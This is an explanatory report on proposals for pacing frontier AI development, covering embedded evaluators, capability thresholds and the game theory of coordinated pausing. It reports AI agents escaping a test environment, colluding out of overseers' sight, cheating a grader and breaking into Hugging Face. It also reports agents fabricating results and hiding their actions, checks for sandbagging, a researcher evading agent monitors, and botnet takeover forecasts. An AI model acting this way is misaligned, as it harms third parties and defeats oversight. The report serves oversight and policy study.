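# Coordinating frontier AI developers through evaluator access and capability thresholds

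## What are AI companies proposing, and what danger are they responding to?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Examples include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. In 2026, the heads of several of these companies began to propose what they call pacing, in which the whole industry would together slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

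Rival AI companies have proposed several measures, which do not form a single plan. Embedded evaluators would be outside assessors who work inside a developer for a long period, with nearly the same access as an employee. A capability ceiling is a level that developers would agree not to pass until they meet a stated safety condition. A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a company could not use its new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Governments would mediate between the companies or enforce their agreements. As of early December 2026, nearly all of this is still proposals and voluntary promises.

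### How companies make and test a frontier model

Developers build a model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next small piece of text (a "token") across a vast body of writing and code. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks progress at this stage is the best guide to how AI is advancing. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises his view that pretraining produces a very large predictor through a simple but hard-to-interpret process, and that later techniques bring out what the predictor can do. The most important of these is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for completing tasks well. It does much to turn a text predictor into an agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself.

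Nobody designs the resulting abilities one at a time. Pachocki stressed that OpenAI could not easily have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level of prediction. He expects more abilities to appear in the next models, and OpenAI may not be testing for them.

So developers have to use evaluations to find out what their models can do. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds such work, uses "evaluation" to mean the whole process of measuring a model's performance, including the tasks, the test conditions and the grading. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives an example from biology. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

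A capability threshold requires a developer to have stronger safeguards in place if evaluations show that a model has reached a specified level of ability. Some developers publish safety frameworks that name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. A standard example is helping people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Open Philanthropy points out that people with quite different views of how fast AI will progress can accept conditional rules like these, because the safeguards aren't required until a model reaches the threshold. The weak point is measurement, since a poor evaluation can miss a dangerous ability.

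Release is the last stage, and it sometimes happens in steps. In mid-2026 OpenAI split the release of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after US officials raised concerns about its abilities. By the time a model is released, the developer's own staff have often used it for some time. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, examined this internal use in a May 2026 report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In some of them the agents made up results or tried to hide what they had done. A safety rule that starts at release would not cover such cases, or most of what now worries the heads of the companies.

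### AI that speeds up AI research

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. No company has reported full recursive self-improvement, in which no human takes part. Amodei fears that unchecked recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

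Much of the public evidence comes from one of the AI companies, Anthropic. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that as of May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the real gain because it counts lines of code without measuring their value. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the newest model as they would without AI. Favaro and Clark think the true number is somewhat lower.

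The more informative results separate carrying out research from choosing what to research. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times.

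To test judgement, the company picked 129 moments from real sessions because the researcher had gone down a wrong path, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

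Favaro and Clark argue that research would keep accelerating even if models never acquired good judgement, because most AI progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. They also report that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which is worrying because review is one of the main ways people keep control of the work.

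Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reported that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August and took some part in more than 90%. Anthropic also let METR examine internal data and interview staff. METR concluded in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder for others to check.

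It is less clear how much of the speedup is due to AI. Amodei calls AI the primary driver across the industry. McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much, and he reported METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in its pretraining results in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. The evidence that research is accelerating is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI is the main cause. This matters for policy because, if the main cause is investment in research and computing power, limits on using AI in research will slow progress less than Amodei hopes.

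### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Amodei's second reason is an incident at a competitor. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI technology. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models were taking a cybersecurity test and stole the answers to it. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

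OpenAI then let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate on its premises. Their report, which came out in late August, described how agents that OpenAI had intended to run in isolation had communicated with each other. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that about 1,200 of them found an unapproved message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 took part in the attack. Some of the test problems had no solution. The agents looked for ways to cheat and to get false answers past the automated grader, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes the attack as part of that search. Some agents ran experiments that ended their own chance of success but gave the others useful information. The investigators found the line "We should obey collective"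 in the written reasoning of one of these agents.

Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. Researchers call this misalignment: a system's goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended.

OpenAI let the outside researchers examine only the week of the attack on Hugging Face and gave them only a few days in its offices, although the agents had been breaking into systems unnoticed for two months, The Indian Express reported in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The researchers had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to go through it. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. OpenAI published a separate, less detailed account of the whole two months and called the episode the first known case of a group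 of agents attacking without authorisation. The company and the researchers agree on the core of what happened, but knowledge of the weeks before the attack remains limited.

After the episode, several outside experts told Nolan's magazine, Fortune, that OpenAI may have crossed the threshold its safety policy labels "critical", at which the company has pledged to pause development until it can build better controls. As of late July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. Outsiders cannot settle the question as long as a developer is the only judge of whether it has crossed its own threshold.

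Amodei concedes that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a group of agents with the same misalignment and more ability could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that capabilities keep growing at about their recent rate and that companies fail to correct or contain the misalignment in the meantime. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is at least as alarmed. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" and doubted that another warning would come in time.

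Amodei also rejects the idea that this was one company's failure. Anthropic and Meta have reported smaller incidents of their own, and he wants every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

### Pacing, a pause and a ban

Calls to slow AI down predate these proposals. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model. Musk signed the letter, but the laboratories continued training.

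Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment risks was, he writes, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. He believes that if companies spent an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels, they would greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Companies may well not use the time that way. In a week of July that Anthropic measured, 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work, Infobae reported.

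A pause, as in the 2023 letter, temporarily stops the training of more capable models. A ban forbids building a certain kind of system, and some campaigners want one for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Under pacing, companies keep training and releasing models, but more slowly. In Amodei's version, companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He says this does not mean halting training or technical progress.

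Pacing, pauses and capability ceilings overlap in practice. A ceiling that lifts once developers meet a safety condition amounts to pacing if they meet it within months, and to a pause with no end date if they cannot. Pacing can also include short halts at single companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic each reported one in the autumn.

### From an employee statement to common limits

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 people signed it within a day or so. The signatories included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen from OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment work at Google. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down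 alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this was the clever part of the drafting, because people could sign if they wanted a way to slow development, whether or not they thought it was time to use it. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of support for an actual slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signatories do not agree with each other, and their comments support this. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and wants the companies to coordinate to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking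 Machines, stressed the importance of common knowledge that coordination might be needed, and hoped that companies would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement, while Meta declined to comment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast the same day that the industry may have to pace development so that society has time to harden itself against the new capabilities.

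Amodei's essay of 12 September turned the request into a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

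Anthropic committed to taking step one immediately, whatever its competitors did. The Indian Express reported that the evaluators would get desks, access badges and company laptops, with permissions mostly comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. Amodei modeled this on banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Step one lets outsiders check companies' promises, but the promises to slow down come only in steps two and three. He thinks step two needs government help because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down. For step three, he suggests starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons, and perhaps later adding a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

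Amodei's competitors replied within a day or so. Altman made the most definite promise in these first replies, which was to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. He also agreed on the need to pace the frontier, but his promise did not cover speed. On 13 September he added that companies need not wait for legislation or a competition-law exemption before starting, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Musk wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though the details still needed work, and linked it to his company's own proposal for an industry-wide standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Others, including the investor David Sacks, questioned Amodei's motives.

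On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on internal and external safety checks that carries no penalties (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). The Accord does not include pacing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the companies' terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

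The next proposals came from OpenAI and started from capability rather than verification, Amodei's starting point. On 22 November Pachocki called for developers to commit to common limits, based partly on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), and not to cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Altman backed the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Pachocki argues that the limits are urgent because AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and safety work is unlikely to keep up.

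Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, broadened this on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, with limits that could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They propose that the test for the first threshold be monitorability, or how reliably people or other systems can tell what a model is doing and why. They also disclosed that in September OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, although this weakened its competitive position and it did not know whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards.

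On the same day, Amodei called for legislation on risk assessment, independent testing and oversight. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment.

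## Why would a company slow down only if its rivals do too?

A company that slows down by itself bears all the losses. It earns less, and its rivals catch up or pull ahead. Much of the benefit, a lower risk of disaster, goes to everyone else, including the companies that kept going. Economists call this a collective action problem. Amodei therefore wants developers to coordinate their pace, which he argues would give them time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage.

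### A two-company example

Two companies each choose whether to pace or race. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither company is reckless or doubts the danger.

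Now suppose the two agree to pace, and that each has a probability p of detecting it if the other secretly races. Detection ends the agreement, after which both race and get 1. A company that cheats while its rival complies gets on average

1 × p + 4 × (1 − p) = 4 − 3p.

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, which is more than 4 − 3p whenever p is above one third.

The one-third threshold depends on how much a company gains by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, p would have to exceed seven ninths, or about 78%. Anthropic wrote in June that the incentive to defect quietly is "enormous", because a company that continues while others pause could inherit the lead. It also wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Amodei wants embedded evaluators partly because they would raise p.

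The calculation also assumes that the rival complies. If the rival cheats, an honest company gets 1 if it detects the cheating and 0 if it doesn't, so it would have done better to cheat as well. Detection therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation, because each company still has to guess what the other will do. When p is 50%, complying is the better choice only if a company thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to comply. When p is 90%, a likelihood of about 6% is enough, so companies that trust each other very little can still cooperate.

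The example leaves out a lot. There are more than two frontier developers. If five companies sign an agreement and each is 90% likely to keep it, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 59%. Some companies are also further ahead than others. A company well ahead can slow down for a while and stay ahead, while a company that is behind gains most when others pause.

The largest omission from these payoffs is a catastrophe that hits everyone. If racing alone carried more than a one in four chance of a disaster that left the racer with nothing, its payoff of 4 would average less than the 3 from pacing together, and a company would no longer want to race against a rival that paces. But if the rival is racing anyway, a company that stops is still exposed to the rival's disaster, so it can believe the danger is grave and still decline to stop alone.

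### Coordinated pausing

Two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, designed an agreement for this situation in September 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed five steps:

1. Developers or outside organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
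3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the threshold that set off the pause.

In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a test result starts the pause, and this can happen again with every new model, whereas the 2023 open letter asked for a single pause of fixed length. Alaga and Schuett left open how bad a result has to be to count as a failure and which models count as similar. Both definitions would matter a great deal in practice.

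They described four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when to resume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer | Money and prestige may outweigh public pressure |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together | A company can pay the penalty and carry on |
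| Mutual auditor | One auditor that works for all of them | The auditor | Developers may not trust one auditor with so much power |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them |

Alaga and Schuett liked the voluntary version least. They thought developers should eventually face a legal requirement, but they considered the mutual auditor close to the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept. An auditor can also tell every developer about a failed test, which reduces the risk of breaking competition law because the companies don't have to discuss it among themselves.

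Some of the problems they saw are forms of cheating. Developers could train models to pass the tests without making them safer, or deploy a different model from the one the auditor tested. They noted that outside testers had examined a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI released. Private test questions and technical checks that the tested and deployed models match would help. A company in the lead could also dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and one that had fallen behind might do it to catch up.

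Other problems would arise even if everyone were honest. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, so safety work during a pause could still advance the competition over capabilities. Companies could also refine their methods on small models, then apply all the improvements at once when the pause ended, causing a sudden jump in capability. The authors thought a pause would have to slow capabilities research itself to prevent that. They thought the worry that Chinese companies would use a pause to catch up was overblown at the time.

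Alaga and Schuett acknowledged that they had no empirical evidence for the benefits because nobody had tried the scheme. In 2026 a leading developer took something like the second step, but the third did not follow.

### What companies have done alone

In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that the cybersecurity risk from Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "critical" threshold at which its safety policy calls for a pause. OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs and product work continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time the company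 had paused parts of its development for safety reasons.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave few figures. One, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, is that new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of its riskiest work. OpenAI said it would not pass that cost on to customers. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Lost time probably matters more to a frontier developer than sums of that size.

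Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not join the slowdown. Four days before OpenAI published the details, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That judgement may have been sound for Anthropic's models, but it meant the two companies might release models on different schedules while both were preparing to go public. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration.

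By September Altman was telling staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though they could find it hard to agree, as Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). In public he argued that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks and that competitive pressure does not justify recklessness, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

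OpenAI slowed down twice more that month. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, a pause it disclosed on 30 November, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI later used the September pause to argue for shared standards, under which a company would not lose ground for being careful.

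In the autumn, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted this and he would extend the delay if safety work was not far enough along by January. He called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also held back the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

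The Japanese outlet Mynavi News reported that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months, with more than 100 others to follow. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, as it did at OpenAI, so Alaga and Schuett's worry that capabilities could jump afterwards applies to both companies.

Outsiders have little way to check this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Its author still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic told investors in its October share prospectus that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to the business and warned that safety measures could slow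 Anthropic's progress relative to competitors.

The stock market reaction doesn't clearly measure the cost of the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, but the stock also joined major indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy it.

Companies have slowed down alone, contrary to a literal reading of the two-company example, but the known delays are short. Two or six weeks is less than the few months that typically separate American developers, so a company near the front can delay that long without necessarily losing its place. Sales also continued. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November, and the delayed model would not have reached customers for some time anyway. Companies will therefore give up part of a lead by themselves, but this record includes no case of one knowingly letting a rival pass it for the sake of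 safety.

### Promises that depend on rivals

On paper, several companies had promised to go further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve safety policies developers had published by December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Meta, for example, committed to stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. The policy of Musk's xAI set no conditions for halting development.

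Some of these promises had exceptions for what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar exception. If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, since it would add little to the total risk. This logic is reasonable for one company, but if every company has such a clause, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them.

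In its original policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

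Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons when it announced the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. These uncertain results gave it a weak case for asking others to act. Some of the strictest safeguards may also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as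 "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt protections that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of misuse, and to advise policymakers on detecting the threats. It has promised to aim for the industry-wide standard only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

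A company has good reason to promise to pace only if its rival does, because the condition gives the rival a reason to pace too. If A promises to pace whatever happens, B gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If A promises to pace only as long as B does, B still gets 3 by pacing but only 1 by racing. Anthropic made such an offer in June, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Lawfare noted that it was unusual for a market leader to say it was prepared to halt its most lucrative products on those terms.

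The offer to slow down if rivals do is credible only to the extent that compliance can be checked. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and none of that existed. The Tech Trenches newsletter called the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That is too strong, because companies could build the missing system, and embedded evaluators are a start. But Anthropic gave up its old commitment in February, before there was anything to replace it, so its later delay was voluntary.

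### The race to the top

Amodei has a more hopeful account of competition, a "race to the top" in which one company shows that a responsible practice is workable and its rivals adopt it to avoid looking worse. In a race to the bottom, by contrast, companies cut safety work to keep up with each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

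Rivals appear to copy each other's safeguards. Anthropic adopted the first safety policy of its kind, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Some companies later added similar filters to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union began to require companies to publish safety frameworks. Altman also matched Amodei's promise on embedded evaluators.

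The companies mostly copied measures they could afford, however. Anthropic says it introduced its own filters and related protections at reasonable cost. Slowing down is different because a rival benefits directly from not doing the same. Recruits and customers may prefer a company with better safeguards, but customers who want the most capable model have a reason to leave a company that delays. In August, OpenAI's example did not persuade Anthropic that it needed to pause. Anthropic delayed later, and Amodei did not present that delay as a response to OpenAI's.

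The usual reply to Amodei is that a company has to be near the front to lead a race to the top, and being there speeds up the race. He concedes this, writing that the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead. In October he gave the example of Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company held back from February to June, probably losing a significant part of a several-month lead.

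Critics doubt that it is enough for a company to slow down only if its rivals do. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried but argues that their work makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI. Rob Miles, who makes AI safety videos and was debating Shapira, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the problem, but he too said it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

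A critic whom Willison (2026) quoted in June proposed that the company with the best model should let everyone else use it for frontier AI research but not do so itself. The critic claimed that this would stop the frontier from advancing, but a rival could use the model to build a better one. The objection to Anthropic's own conduct is stronger, because a leader that uses its best model to build the next one advances the frontier and widens its lead.

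Whether Anthropic has made AI development safer overall depends on what its rivals would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Its influence on their safeguards is fairly well documented, but its influence on how fast they develop AI is much harder to see. Anthropic itself has been developing AI faster.

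## What can evaluators working inside a company verify?

A frontier developer could break a promise to slow down without customers noticing by training a more capable model and letting only its own staff use it. Evaluators who test only released products would miss this, so what evaluators can verify depends largely on how much internal access they have.

| Access | What an evaluator can check | What stays hidden |
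|---|---|---|
| Tests of a released model | What the public version can do | Unreleased models, training and internal use |
| Tests before release | Dangerous abilities, before customers can use them | How staff have already used the model, and any later changes to it |
| Internal data and documents | Progress across unreleased models, and whether the company's evidence supports its claims | Anything the company leaves out of what it hands over |
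| A desk, badge and laptop | Training and decisions as they happen, and what staff say about them | Areas the company puts off limits, and whatever a small team has no time to read |

METR has worked in all four ways. Testing from outside needs the least cooperation. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, examined public models for skills that help with AI research, and found the skills improving fast and getting harder to measure. But Anthropic's public models were no longer its best. Between July and October the company had finished training three newer ones that it had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

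Before a release, a developer can show evaluators more than the model's answers. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning when it tested the OpenAI model in 2025. The review found many cases of cheating. It also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not scoring low on purpose, which a model might do to seem less dangerous than it is. Test scores alone could hardly have shown this. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Such answers help only if the company is honest and knows what its staff are doing.

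Internal documents let an evaluator check a company's reasoning. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report based its assessment of the danger from automated AI research partly on a survey of staff about using the company's models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received a draft of an internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions for its review. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions made it weak evidence, a problem that no test of a model would have exposed. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

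Evaluators working inside a company can run experiments on the company itself. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic testing the monitoring software that checks the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and got past the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

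An evaluator who works inside a company every day has a better chance of finding missing evidence than a visitor, who has to notice gaps in the material the company provides. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI and outside researchers first planned two days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The researchers ended up with six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

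### The promises and the terms

In his September pledge, Amodei asks embedded evaluators to check commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of models and their training (the pledge is quoted in full in Dave Karpf, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). He calls their work the key step for verifying any promise about pacing. Anthropic adds in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to employees.

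Checking whether a company has slowed down is probably the easiest of these jobs. An evaluator who could see the schedule and computing records could confirm, for example, that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run, and could publish a yes or no without revealing to rivals how the model works.

Incidents are harder to verify because someone has to notice them first. OpenAI, for example, did not notice its agents' break-ins for two months. Evaluators who read the same logs as the company's safety staff may miss the same incidents, although they have less reason to assume that nothing is wrong.

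Nobody yet has a settled way to assess alignment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about keeping control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works for METR but was giving her own views, wants evaluators to act less like auditors checking claims off a list and more like scientists, who form hypotheses about the danger and look for many kinds of evidence. If she is right, embedded evaluators can tell the public whether a company has paused, but it will be much longer before they can say whether it used the pause to make its models safe.

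OpenAI matched Amodei's pledge within days. It said assessors should have "editorial independence", disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and agree with the company on scope and access before testing. The company could still protect sensitive information.

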